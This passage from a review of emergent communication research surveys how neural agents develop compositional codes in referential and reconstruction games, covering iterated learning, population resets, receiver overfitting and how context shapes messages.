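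Longer messages were associated with higher topographic similarity in all four cases, and with better generalisation when the reserved values alternated with the others. Denamganaï and Walker conclude that a larger vocabulary is harmful, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four correlations between vocabulary size and topographic similarity is significant, and the only significant correlation between vocabulary size and success on unseen combinations is positive.

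Denamganaï and Walker found that a channel far larger than necessary, with a vocabulary of 100 symbols and messages of up to 20 symbols, gave higher topographic similarity than one that barely fitted the items. In Chaabouni and colleagues' reconstruction game, scores had fallen as the number of possible messages grew. Denamganaï and Walker suggest that the training method explains the difference, since earlier results in favour of tight channels came from REINFORCE-like methods. But they also used images and a different game, so the cause remains uncertain.

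Bailey and colleagues use the distinction between message length and vocabulary to explain another conflict between findings. Mordatch and Abbeel found in 2017 that rewarding agents for using fewer symbols made their codes more compositional. Luna and colleagues found in 2020 that a similar pressure, which also shortened the messages, made agents generalise worse. Bailey and colleagues think the shorter messages caused the worse generalisation. If so, efforts to make invented codes as brief as human language may make them less compositional.

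### From attributes to pixels

Lazaridou and colleagues then gave the agents raw images. Each showed one object, in one of eight colours and one of five shapes, somewhere on a coloured floor. The agents' image networks started untrained, so they could learn what to look for only from the game. The table compares four versions of the game. The "colour alone" column shows how often a receiver would succeed if it knew only the target's colour and guessed among the candidates that match it.

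| Game | Distinct messages | Success on new images | Colour alone | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 19 distractors | 1,068 | 93.6% | 37.2% | 0.13 |
| B: 1 distractor | 13 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 0.006 |
| C: 1 distractor, target in a different place for each agent | 8 | 85.7% | 93.2% | 0.07 |
| D: as C, with five colours | 5 | 89.9% | 89.6% | 0.06 |

In game A, messages began with the object's horizontal position and ended with its vertical position. A simple classifier could read the position from the sender's internal representation 95.3% of the time and the shape 90.2%, but the colour only 24.7%. With one distractor, the code shrank to 13 messages that did not reflect the object's attributes. In game C, the target's position differed between the two agents' views, so position was useless and the messages mostly described colour. Game D's five messages distinguished objects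 only by colour, which was enough to win nine rounds in ten. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the codes overfitted to the particular game.

Pixels make structured messages harder because the attributes are entangled, so no single number in the image represents any one of them. In an attribute vector, changing red to blue alters the same two numbers whatever the shape, and some of this structure carries over into the messages even before training. In an image, moving a red cube across the floor can change far more numbers than replacing it with a red cylinder. The sender has to learn which differences matter, and from the game it learns only about those that help distinguish the target from the distractors.

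Kuciński and colleagues prove that if all combinations of attributes are equally common, rearranging which item has which attributes leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The agents therefore cannot discover from the data alone that objects have a colour and a shape, rather than the shape and "matching" that made Code B look compositional. Something else has to favour the human description, such as the design of the networks or the answers the game requires. To test how much the image network contributed, the researchers cut the pictures into tiles and shuffled them. Accuracy without noise fell from 97% to 79% with tiles 16 pixels wide and to 53% with tiles 8 pixels wide, and the compositionality scores fell too. Convolutional networks therefore seem to help agents find shapes and colours.

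Denamganaï and Walker gave agents the same items as attribute vectors and as raw images. This is a better way to measure the effect of images than comparing scores from Lazaridou and colleagues' two studies, which used different items and numbers of candidates. The choice of which values to reserve for the test made a large difference with images but no significant difference with attribute vectors. The agents that saw images were probably relying partly on how closely a new picture resembled familiar ones.

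### Agents that can look at one thing at a time

Changing the design of the agents can undo some of the entanglement. In *Emergent Communication with Attention*, Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023) used images of two items of clothing, such as a T-shirt and a trainer, at random places on a black background. The ten types of clothing made 45 possible pairs, with 30 used for training and 15 for testing. Messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of 20, so a compositional code could give each type of clothing its own symbol.

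An existing image network turned each picture into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. The ordinary agents averaged the grid into a single vector, which mixed the two items. The agents with attention kept all 49 vectors. For each symbol, they scored how well each vector matched their current state, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and used the weighted average of the vectors. The sender could therefore focus on the T-shirt while choosing one symbol and on the trainer while choosing the other. Both kinds of agent had the same number of parameters.

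Pairs in which both agents had attention generalised better and had higher topographic similarity, whether they used LSTMs or transformers. Giving attention to only one agent in an LSTM pair did not raise topographic similarity. Higher training accuracy alone does not explain the better generalisation, because some pairs without attention reached a similar training accuracy, about 75%, and still generalised worse than every pair with attention.

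Ri and colleagues could also see which part of the picture an agent attended to when it used each symbol. Some symbols always went with one type of clothing, and others covered several similar types, such as pullovers, coats and shirts. A few went with no particular part of the picture, and messages that contained one of these succeeded only 27.7% of the time in a test with 45 candidates, compared with 45.3% overall.

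The advantage of attention may be smaller in other games. The two items in this game never overlapped, so attending to one place at a time suited it unusually well, whereas an object's colour and shape occupy the same place. The reported scores also come from the ten best runs in each setting. Still, Auersperger and Pecina had found similar benefits from attention a year earlier with attribute vectors, which have no spatial layout.

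### How small the networks are

Kottur and colleagues used recurrent networks with only 50 hidden units, as did Lazaridou and colleagues, and Ri and colleagues used 256. Bailey and colleagues warn that methods that help agents of this size might not help larger ones. Resnick and colleagues found that more capacity generally helped, but they tested only up to 1.7 million parameters.

It is also unclear which type of network to scale up. According to Bailey and colleagues, Perkins found in 2021 that recurrent networks learned an artificial compositional language more efficiently than transformers did, while Hupkes and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers generalised better than LSTMs on compositional tasks. Neither result came from agents inventing a code together. In May 2026, Bailey and colleagues described the effect of transformers on invented codes as underexplored.

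## Teaching the code to new agents

In most of the experiments so far, the same two networks trained together from start to finish, and no other network had to learn their code. Human languages pass from parents to children, who hear only a small sample of what speakers could say. The linguist Simon Kirby and others argue that this repeated learning can itself produce compositional structure. They study it through iterated learning, in which each generation learns from a sample of the previous generation's messages and then produces messages for the next generation to learn from.

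A learner can work out the rest of a compositional code from a sample, but not the rest of a holistic one. With the sixteen coloured shapes, a sample is enough to learn the compositional code if it includes every colour and every shape. Eight messages chosen at random do so 70% of the time, and twelve do so more than 99% of the time. A learner that had seen eight messages of the holistic code, and knew which eight were left, would have a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching them all to the right objects. A holistic code therefore changes in almost every generation, while a regular pattern that appears by chance tends to last.

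The argument also requires learners to generalise by attribute, which people do readily but neural networks might not. And it requires them to use the code to communicate, because the easiest code to pass on is a degenerate one, with the same message for everything.

### Eighty generations of networks

Ren and colleagues first checked whether neural networks learn compositional codes more easily than other codes. They taught new agents ready-made codes for 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. One code was perfectly compositional, and another used the same messages but scrambled which combinations they stood for. Both senders and receivers learned the compositional code faster.

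Their explanation is that training on one item also changes the network's output for similar items. If a sender learns to call a blue circle "ab", it also becomes more likely to begin its message for a blue square with "a". In a compositional code this change is correct. If the blue square is "ba", as it might be in a holistic code, the change is a mistake that later training has to undo.

A sender learning an irregular code also produced more regular messages partway through training than it did at the end. If training stops early, the student's code can therefore be more regular than its teacher's. Ren and colleagues built their algorithm around this effect:

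1. Start with a new sender and a new receiver, both with random weights.
2. Train the sender briefly to imitate the previous generation's messages. The first generation imitates random messages.
3. Keep the sender fixed and train the receiver to understand it by playing the referential game.
4. Let the two play together, with both learning by REINFORCE. Ambiguous messages lead to failures, so this step discourages them.
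5. Collect the sender's messages for the items, and return to step 1.

Step 3 protects what the sender has learned. When the researchers left it out, topographic similarity fell as soon as the sender started playing with an untrained receiver.

The sender in step 5 describes all the items, so the next sender has limited training time instead of the limited examples in Kirby's argument. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* points out that most neural versions of iterated learning similarly restrict how much a student can learn from its examples rather than how many it sees.

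The amount of imitation in step 2 made a large difference. The table gives averages over the last ten of 80 generations:

| Rounds of imitation | Success in the game | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 0.20 |
| 400 | 93% | 0.84 |
| 1,500 | 96% | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 0.84 |

A sender that imitates its predecessor too little learns almost nothing from it, so each generation starts again, while a sender that imitates too much also copies the irregularities in the predecessor's code. Agents that the researchers never reset reached a similarity of only about 0.3.

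In one of the final codes, the first symbol gave the colour and the second gave the shape for 61 of the 64 items. The exceptions were the green triangle, which had the same message as the green circle, and the yellow star and red capsule, whose messages were swapped. Iterated learning also worked with a vocabulary of 72 symbols, enough to give each item its own, so the channel did not force the sender to combine symbols. Similarity still averaged 0.79 for two-symbol messages.

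Ren and colleagues then left some items out of training and tested the agents on them:

| Agents reset each generation | 8 items left out | 16 left out | 32 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| Receiver only | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| Sender only | 60% | 28% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 76% | 56% |

Across runs with different amounts of imitation and receiver training, topographic similarity and success on unseen items had a correlation of 0.93. This does not show that more regular codes caused better generalisation, because the runs differed in how well the newcomers had been prepared, which affects both measures. The result therefore may not contradict Chaabouni and colleagues, who found almost no link between the two in 2020.

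### A sender with a series of receivers

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, trained the same sender throughout each run, with either a series of new receivers or a single one. The sender described each of 32 coloured shapes with two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the receiver chose among five candidates. In one condition, a new receiver replaced the old one every 6,000 training steps, for 50 in all. In the other, a single receiver trained for all 300,000 steps. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

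Li and Bowling compared senders whose receivers were reset during training with senders that kept a single receiver. Both conditions ended with about 97% success. To measure how easy each code was to teach, Li and Bowling froze the sender, trained 30 new receivers on its messages and recorded how quickly they improved. Codes from senders trained with resets were easier to learn and became easier still as training went on, while codes from senders with a single receiver became harder. Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. The difference is reliable but modest, and far smaller than the gains Ren and colleagues got from resetting both agents.

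Li and Bowling expected a group of receivers of different ages to work even better, since the sender would always have a newcomer to teach and the changes would be less abrupt. Instead, staggered resets gave a similarity of 0.57 with two receivers and 0.56 with ten. Resetting all ten at once brought it back to 0.59.

They attribute the benefit of abrupt resets to the sender's entropy bonus, which rewards varied messages. When a lone receiver is reset, success drops to 20%, which is chance with five candidates. The sender then has little reward to lose by changing its messages, so the bonus has more influence and the sender tries new ones. When one of ten receivers is reset, success falls only to about 82%, so the sender still earns most of its reward by keeping its code. The sender's entropy spiked after abrupt resets, as expected. With half the entropy bonus, the resets had too little effect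 to show the benefit, so at least part of the gain depends on the sender's exploration.

### Replacing a few agents at a time

In a population, new agents can learn a code from agents that already share it, without anyone collecting messages for them to imitate. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, using the question-and-answer game of Kottur and colleagues with five Q-bots and five A-bots. Every 25,000 passes through the data, they replaced one Q-bot and one A-bot with untrained agents.

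Cogswell and colleagues also made the test harder. Kottur and colleagues had left individual objects out of training, such as a red filled triangle. An agent with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could still describe that object without having a word for red. Cogswell and colleagues therefore left out every object with certain pairs of values, such as all green dotted objects. On this test, accuracy rose from 13% to 46% in the best case.

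Replacing agents worked better than using single pairs or populations with fixed members in all four vocabulary and memory settings. It made little difference whether the researchers replaced the oldest agents, replaced random ones, or usually replaced the least accurate. The smallest vocabulary and a memoryless A-bot still gave the best results, so replacement added to the benefit of a narrow channel but did not remove the need for one.

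To check that newcomers had learned the existing code, the researchers compared the symbols that different A-bots used for the same object. A-bots from the same population used similar symbols, and those from separately trained pairs did not. One recently added A-bot made the same mistakes as an older one, on green circles, purple circles and red triangles.

In *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020) let the design of the networks change along with the code. They had 16 senders and 16 receivers play a referential game with images of coloured shapes, and replaced a quarter of each group every 5,000 steps. In some runs the newcomers all had the same standard design, while in others they had a slightly altered version of the design that had learned fastest, with a different connection or an extra unit in the recurrent network.

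The changing designs gave the most consistent codes and the highest topographic similarity. When Dagan and colleagues froze a sender and trained a new receiver on its messages, pairing an evolved sender with an evolved receiver also gave the best results. Some of the improvement came from better networks, since the evolved designs beat the standard ones even when starting without an existing code. But evolved receivers did worse with a sender trained in a single pair than with one from a changing population, so the population's code helped too.

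Dagan and colleagues found that, with standard designs, the code was easier to teach than a single pair's only when they had replaced the slowest learners. Cogswell and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of which agents to replace hardly mattered. The two groups used different games and tests, and Dagan and colleagues averaged most of their results over only four runs, so it remains unclear how much the choice matters.

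### Larger groups

People in larger groups tend to invent more systematic languages, even without new generations of learners. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* gives the usual explanation, which is that people find it hard to remember the habits of many partners and so settle on forms that are easy to learn and extend. Neural networks do not automatically show the same effect. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues found little reliable benefit from population size in their photograph games.

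In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) studied population size in a reconstruction game with 256 items. Adding identical agents barely changed topographic similarity or agreement between senders, and it made generalisation slightly worse. They suspected that the agents were too alike, so they varied how often each one updated its weights.

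With two senders and two receivers, the codes were more regular and generalised better when the senders learned faster than the receivers. A receiver that learns very fast can adapt to any unambiguous code, so there is no pressure on the sender to use a simple one. If the receiver learns slowly, the sender has to adapt to what the receiver already understands.

Rita and colleagues then gave every agent its own learning speed. Going from 2 senders and 2 receivers to 20 of each now raised topographic similarity by 22% on average, and the codes varied less between runs. But generalisation stayed about the same, and the large mixed groups still scored below the best group of two senders and two receivers with well-chosen speeds. The benefit therefore probably comes from the slow receivers that a larger group is more likely to include, not from group size itself.

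Other results also suggest that larger populations are not always better. Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, took agents from populations of 2, 6 and 10, kept their image networks and retrained the rest in new pairs. Agents from both larger populations beat those from the smallest, but agents from the population of 6 did significantly better than those from the population of 10. Each agent had only four training partners, so the larger population was less closely connected. The new pairs had to invent their codes from scratch, so the benefit came from how the agents represented images.

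Populations seem to help agents share a code. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents that trained together came to use signals in almost the same way, and recovered when a fourth joined. In 2026, Toquebiau and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with about 100,000 interactions per agent. Success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 95.9%, while their measure of how conventional the agents' usage was stayed between 91% and 92%. Conventions can therefore spread through a thousand agents, but they need not be compositional.

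### Two parts of the loss

Newcomers might also help by preventing overfitting, a benefit unrelated to passing on a code. *Emergent Communication* argues that a permanent receiver learns its training items too specifically, and that resetting it prevents this.

The argument starts from the loss in a reconstruction game. The sender picks message m for item x with probability π(m | x), and the receiver gives the correct item a probability of R(x | m). The loss is the average of −log R(x | m). If the sender stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives the best possible receiver:

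R*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′)

Here p(x) is how often item x occurs, and the sum runs over all items x′. Since log R = log R* + log(R/R*), the loss splits into two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average over m of KL(R*(· | m) ‖ R(· | m))

The information loss, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the item that remains after reading the message, and it depends only on the sender. The other part, the co-adaptation loss, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the actual receiver is from the best one, and both agents can reduce it.

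For example, take four equally common items and a sender that uses the same message for two of them. An ideal receiver would be certain about the other two items and would give the two that share a message a probability of 0.5 each. Those two come up half the time, with a loss of 1 bit each time, so the information loss is 0.5 bits. If the real receiver gives them 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the co-adaptation loss adds 0.16 bits. The receiver can remove the co-adaptation loss by learning, but the information loss remains unless the sender changes its messages.

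To measure the two parts, the researchers froze a trained sender and receiver, then trained a second receiver on the sender's messages until it was close to ideal. The second receiver's loss estimated the information part, and the original receiver's additional loss estimated the co-adaptation part. The items had six attributes of ten values each, for a total of a million, but the agents trained on only 4,000 of them.

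The information loss soon fell to nearly zero on both the training and test items. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training items but rose on the test items. The sender was giving unseen items distinct messages that its own receiver could not decode.

The information part causes little trouble because it only requires messages to differ, and with billions of possible messages for a million items, even randomly chosen messages would rarely match. The co-adaptation part depends on how one particular receiver responds to 4,000 messages, and a neural network can memorise that many. Once the receiver has memorised them, it is nearly ideal on the training items, and the sender gains nothing more from making its code easier to read. The sender may also have shaped its messages around whatever the receiver happened to memorise.

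The co-adaptation loss still helps the sender before that point. When the researchers removed it from the sender's objective, generalisation fell by about 15 percentage points.

### Resetting the receiver or restraining it

The researchers then replaced the receiver after every update of the sender and trained each new one for a set number of steps. With fewer than 50 steps, the receivers learned too little. Between about 50 and 250 steps, the agents did well on both training and test items. Beyond 250, training accuracy stayed at its maximum while test accuracy collapsed. In another version, the researchers used early stopping, training each receiver until it stopped improving on a separate set of items.

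Such frequent resets take a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried standard ways to reduce overfitting in a receiver that is never reset. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They also removed layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network.

| Receiver | Attributes correct on unseen items | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on unseen items |
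|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 58% | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Permanent, dropout | 64% | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Permanent, weight decay | 72% | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Permanent, weight decay and no layer normalisation | 87% | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Reset, early stopping | 95% | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Reset, best fixed number of steps | 95% | 0.42 | 0.97 |

The accuracy column shows how well a newly trained receiver, also stopped early, reads the code, so the scores reflect the quality of the code rather than the original receiver's overfitting. Restricting the sender in the same ways did not help as much as restricting the receiver.

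Generalisation and topographic similarity rose and fell together as the researchers varied the number of steps. They suggest that Chaabouni and colleagues missed this link because all their receivers were permanent, and permanent receivers fall close together at the overfitted end of the range. Resets with early stopping also helped with photographs. They raised accuracy on new faces from 39% to 69% when agents trained on a hundredth of a collection of faces, but only from 94% to 97% when agents trained on the full collection.

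There are two explanations for why resets help. One is iterated learning, in which newcomers favour regular codes because those are quicker to learn. The other is that resets reduce overfitting, because a new receiver has not had time to memorise the training items. The weight-decay results support the overfitting explanation, since a permanent receiver recovered most of the gain in generalisation without resets.

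But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because it requires items that the agents have not seen. In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues trained on all 64 items, and Li and Bowling trained on all 32. There was nothing left to generalise to, and resets still raised topographic similarity. Receiver overfitting also has trouble explaining why resetting only the sender helped so much more in Ren and colleagues' tests than resetting only the receiver. (Their new receivers did play thousands of rounds in each generation, which may have been enough to overfit again.)

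A direct test would train some pairs with a restrained permanent receiver and others with resets, and match them for co-adaptation loss on unseen items. If resets still produced more regular codes, learnability would be contributing to regularity beyond the reduction in co-adaptation, but if the codes were equally regular, resets would be doing little more than weight decay while using more computation. Testing Li and Bowling's suggestion that resets work by making the sender experiment would need a separate control that temporarily increases the sender's entropy bonus while keeping the receiver the same.

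### Combining the pressures

A training scheme presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, called CELEBI, tries to build the pressures for simple and for expressive codes into one procedure. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* describes a reconstruction game with rendered images, in which a sender sends ten symbols. One collection, Shapes3D, shows objects in a coloured room, and the other, MPI3D, shows a robot arm with an object. CELEBI makes three changes to ordinary iterated learning:

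- The receiver tries to rebuild the image after every symbol, much like the impatient receiver of LazImpa, and the loss gives later attempts more weight.
- A new sender does not copy its predecessor's messages. It learns to write messages from which the old receiver rebuilds the same final image. The wording can therefore change as long as the result does not.
- During this imitation, an extra term pushes the messages for different images apart, which discourages the sender from giving everything the same message.

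The researchers ran each version ten times. "Useful length" is the number of symbols the receiver needs before its reconstruction is good enough.

| Training | Shapes3D: similarity / useful length / error | MPI3D: similarity / useful length / error |
|---|---|---|
| No iterated learning | 0.244 / 10.0 / 0.212 | 0.133 / 9.3 / 0.015 |
| Imitating messages | 0.257 / 9.9 / 0.200 | 0.135 / 9.7 / 0.016 |
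| Imitating the final image | 0.283 / 10.0 / 0.176 | 0.156 / 9.7 / 0.020 |
| All three changes | 0.292 / 7.0 / 0.194 | 0.153 / 9.0 / 0.020 |

On Shapes3D, the full scheme raised topographic similarity by about a fifth and shortened the useful part of the message by three symbols. On MPI3D, imitating the final image alone gave slightly higher similarity than the full scheme, and the reconstructions were worse than with no iterated learning. Ordinary iterated learning, in which the sender imitates messages, barely raised similarity on either dataset, whereas in Ren and colleagues' world of 64 items it raised similarity from about 0.3 to over 0.9.

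The similarity scores are still low, although they can't be compared exactly with scores from a world of attribute vectors. The researchers also trained a small network to read the attributes from the messages. On Shapes3D, it named the categorical attributes correctly 45% of the time, compared with 34% for an earlier method that also used discrete messages. Networks that read continuous vectors from standard image compressors got 70% to 72%, so the messages, though more regular, were still a poorer source of information about the images than those vectors.

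## What the agents are asked to refer to

The targets and distractors also influence the code, because naming a property is useful only if it helps the receiver tell the target from the distractors. Suppose the target is a red circle and the distractors are a blue circle and a green circle. "Red" identifies the target, and adding "circle" doesn't help. If a red square replaces the green circle, "red" and "circle" each leave two candidates, so the receiver needs both color and shape to be sure of choosing correctly.

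### When one attribute is enough

In most games the sender can't see the distractors, so it has to describe the target by attributes that usually distinguish it. For the sixteen coloured shapes, the table shows how well a pair would do if its messages gave only the colour and the experimenter picked distractors at random from the fifteen shapes other than the target.

| Distractors | Colour alone identifies the target | Success when naming only colour |
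|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of rounds | 90% |
| 3 | 48% | 73% |
| 7 | 12% | 48% |
| 15 | never | 25% |

With one distractor, naming the shape as well would raise success by only ten points. *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019) tested how agents respond to such weak incentives. Its items had five features with four possible values each, the receiver faced one distractor, and the vocabulary of 1,100 symbols was large enough to name all 1,024 items. Averaged over about 1,000 runs, the agents used only 50 symbols and still won 98.6% of rounds. Fifty evenly used symbols are enough to win about 99% of rounds, so the agents would have gained almost nothing by using more.

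In each run, the symbols carried more information about three of the features than about the other two, and which three varied from run to run. The researchers then made one feature less useful by giving it the same value in 75% of items. Two random items differ on an ordinary feature 75% of the time, but on this one only 41% of the time. The agents learned to ignore it, and their symbols carried only 0.07 bits about it, while the information about each of the other features rose from about 0.6 bits to about 0.8. The agents therefore name the features that are useful for telling items apart, and choose arbitrarily when several are equally useful.

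Random distractors are also unrealistic. Lazaridou and colleagues found that, for everyday concepts, choosing distractors that tend to appear together in real scenes changes which concepts can safely share a message.

### People name the parts when they have to

People may use compositional descriptions because the world is made of recombined parts, regardless of what the conversation requires. In *Function shapes form* (2025), Mankewitz and Hawkins separated this explanation from the pressure of context. They recruited 450 pairs of English speakers and gave each pair 16 abstract black shapes. On each trial, both people saw four of the shapes, and one described the target in a chat box for the other to find. Each pair played 64 trials, swapping roles as they went.

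The experiment had three conditions:

- In the baseline, every shape had a top and a bottom that no other shape shared.
- In the "within-trial" condition, four tops and four bottoms combined to make the 16 shapes, and each display showed two tops with two bottoms in all four combinations.
- In the "across-trial" condition, the shapes also came from four tops and four bottoms, but the four shapes in a display never shared a part.

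Identifying one of four shapes takes 2 bits. In the within-trial condition, each part supplies 1 bit, so the describer has to mention both. In the across-trial condition, either part alone supplies both bits. The world is equally structured in both conditions, which differ only in whether the describer has to mention both parts.

By the last round, pairs in all conditions almost always succeeded. Mankewitz hand-coded a sample of the final descriptions. In the within-trial condition, 89.7% mentioned both parts. In the across-trial condition, 69.2% mentioned just one, such as "diamond bottom". In the baseline, 41.5% described the shape as a whole and 42.7% mentioned one part. An automatic comparison of the wording showed the same pattern, and across-trial pairs became more likely to mention just one part as the game went on.

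The structure of the world was therefore not enough to make people use it. But the participants already spoke a compositional language, so the experiment shows when people choose compositional descriptions, not how such descriptions first arise. Mankewitz and Hawkins note that the across-trial pairs may have been able to describe both parts but had no reason to. They suggest testing people on new combinations of parts before and after the game.

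Context can also affect how fast a convention forms. *From partners to populations* (2021) models how people form conventions, and its simulated agents took longer to settle on a working system when every context contained a distractor from the target's own subcategory.

### How many candidates, and how often they change

Adding distractors makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the target. It can also make the game more repetitive. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, studied both effects. They call a context complex if it is likely to contain items similar to the target, and unpredictable if the candidates change a lot between one pass through the data and the next. For a set of items X and a candidate set C drawn from it:

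unpredictability = 1 − |C| / |X|

Experiments with people give reason to expect unpredictability to matter. Someone who repeatedly has to identify a striped T-shirt among cups learns that "T-shirt" is enough. If a plain T-shirt turns up now and then, it is safer always to mention the stripes. The same reasoning applies to networks. In the extreme case where each item always appeared with the same single distractor, two messages would be enough for any number of items, because the sender would only have to give the two members of each pair different messages.

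Guo and colleagues used 10,000 items with four attributes of ten values each. Messages were six symbols long, with a vocabulary of ten symbols. Each item has 36 near neighbours, which differ from it in only one attribute. The table shows how the two properties of the context change with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Chance that a near neighbour is among the distractors | Unpredictability |
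|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 30% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0 |

To compare the codes, the researchers recorded each trained sender's messages for all the items. They then trained new receivers on 90% of the items, in games with 2 to 10,000 candidates, and tested them on the remaining 10%. They call one code more expressive than another if new receivers do better with it in some games and no worse in the rest. A holistic code can name every item and still do badly with new receivers, so this measures more than how much information the messages carry.

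When the candidates stayed the same throughout training, games with more candidates produced better codes in every test. Games with changing candidates produced better codes in every test than games with the same number of fixed candidates. With changing candidates, the best codes came from games with 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 candidates. Codes were slightly worse with 7,500 or 10,000 candidates, and progressively worse still with 100, 10 and 2. Games with 1,000 and 2,500 candidates also produced better codes than games with 10,000 at other channel and network sizes.

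Guo and colleagues interpret the peak as a trade-off between complexity and unpredictability. But their training method uses the other items in a batch as distractors, so the number of candidates is also the batch size. With 1,000 candidates the networks update their weights ten times per pass through the data, and with 10,000 only once. Some of the decline for the largest candidate sets may therefore come from batch size. The results for small candidate sets are harder to explain this way, and they fit the later finding that agents trained with more candidates did better on new photographs.

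Guo and colleagues also found that easy games make senders reuse messages heavily, an effect the researchers call message type collapse. With the usual loss and up to 100 candidates, senders used fewer than 500 different messages for the 10,000 items. With the batch method, they used about 5,000 in the game with 10 candidates and more than 2,000 in the game with two. The 2,000 surprised the researchers, who estimate that 40 messages, one per attribute value, would be enough with two candidates. But the sender sees only the target and can't know which attribute will differ. Forty evenly used messages would allow about 98.75% success, so agents still gain a little from using more.

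They recommend at least 1,000 candidates, or a tenth of the items if there are few. An alternative is to remove the candidates and have the listener reconstruct the item. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) found by a similar test that codes from reconstruction games were more expressive than those from referential games, as one would expect if rebuilding an item requires more information than picking it out.

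### Seeing the target from another position

Showing the sender and receiver different versions of the target can make some properties useless to name. In the game with different photographs of the same thing, the aim was to push agents towards concepts. Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, took the idea from object constancy, the ability of people and animals to recognise an object when its position or lighting changes. Each of their images showed one object, which had one of three shapes, three colours, two sizes and nine positions. In one version of the game, the receiver's target had the same shape, colour and size as the sender's but a different position. In another, only the brightness of the image differed.

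The codes from these versions scored highest on the researchers' measures of compositionality and in tests on unseen objects, and they reflected higher-level properties of the objects more closely. In the 2018 pixel game, changing the object's position between the two agents' views produced only eight messages, mostly about colour. The number of distractors probably explains much of the difference. With one distractor and eight colours, a colour-only code wins more than 90% of rounds. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues used three distractors and three colours, so a colour-only code would win only about 60% of rounds, and the agents had to name another property too.

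The experiment does not fully separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the image network. The researchers trained a new image network for each version by having agents play that version once, so the final agents started with features that already suited their game. They also averaged only three runs per version.

### Naming what several items share

When the target is a single red circle, the sender has no reason to treat red and circle as separate ideas, even if it has to mention both. Suppose the sender instead sees a red circle, a red square and a red star, and the receiver has to find all the red things in a mixed set. The message then has to convey what the targets have in common, because a name for one item would not help.

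In one common design, the sender turns each target into a vector and averages the vectors. If the vectors list attributes and the targets are a red circle, a red square and a red star, the average has 1 in the slot for red and 1/3 in the slots for circle, square and star. The shared property therefore has a higher value than the properties that differ. With a single target, all of its properties have the value 1.

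Games of this kind go back to a 2021 study by Mu and Goodman. They argued that talking about a single object in a scene both agents can see encourages codes that overfit and are useful for little beyond picking out that object. They therefore compared the standard game with one about sets of objects, and with another in which each agent sees its own examples of a concept, so that the message can't depend on details of particular images. The games about sets made the codes considerably more systematic and easier to interpret. According to *CtD*, their best code scored 0.66 out of 1 for adjusted mutual information, which measures how closely messages match descriptions of the concepts, corrected for chance.

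Sets also let researchers study logical operations, since the targets can be "everything that is not red" or "everything that is blue or a circle". Mu and Goodman's method, ACRe (approximate compositional reconstruction), tries to learn these operations from the agents' messages. For NOT, it learns a function from pairs of messages, such as those for "red" and "not red", then tries to produce the message for another concept's negation. For AND and OR, the function combines two messages. ACRe resembles tree reconstruction error with a learned rule, and it has the same risk that a flexible rule will memorise the code. Testing the rule on unseen concepts guards against this.

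Concepts can also differ in how general they are. In a 2022 game by Ohmer and others, the concept could be as broad as "circle" or as narrow as "red dotted circle", so the sender had to convey which attributes mattered. The agents learned the game and could communicate about new concepts. The sender sometimes left out irrelevant attributes and sometimes used symbols to mark them as irrelevant. The messages reflected the compositional structure of the concepts, which suggests that needing both broad and narrow descriptions favours compositional codes.

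A concept's generality and the similarity of the distractors both affect how much information a message needs. *Context Shapes Emergent Communication about Concepts at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2024) therefore varies them independently, from specific to generic concepts and from fine to coarse contexts. *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on concepts more general or more specific than any they had encountered, and found that they could adapt their messages without further training.

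### Learning words before phrases

*CtD* ("composition through decomposition") trains agents to name single concepts first, then has them describe combinations. The sender has a codebook, a list of learned vectors that each serve as one word.

1. In the "decompose" step, the sender sees at least two targets that have one listed concept in common, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It sends the words whose vectors are closest to the average of the targets.
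2. In the "compose" step, the targets share a whole phrase, such as "blue triangle". The sender again sends the closest words, now as many as the phrase has concepts. None of the phrases in the test appear in training.

The researchers compared agents that went through both steps with agents that went through only one. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the phrase test, then the Concept-Best-Matching score, which is 1 if every word corresponds to exactly one concept. The figures are averages of five runs.

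| Training | Five attributes, as vectors | Images of coloured shapes | Images of two digits | QR codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases only | 25% / 0.25 | 26% / 0.47 | 41% / 0.58 | 98% / 0.17 |
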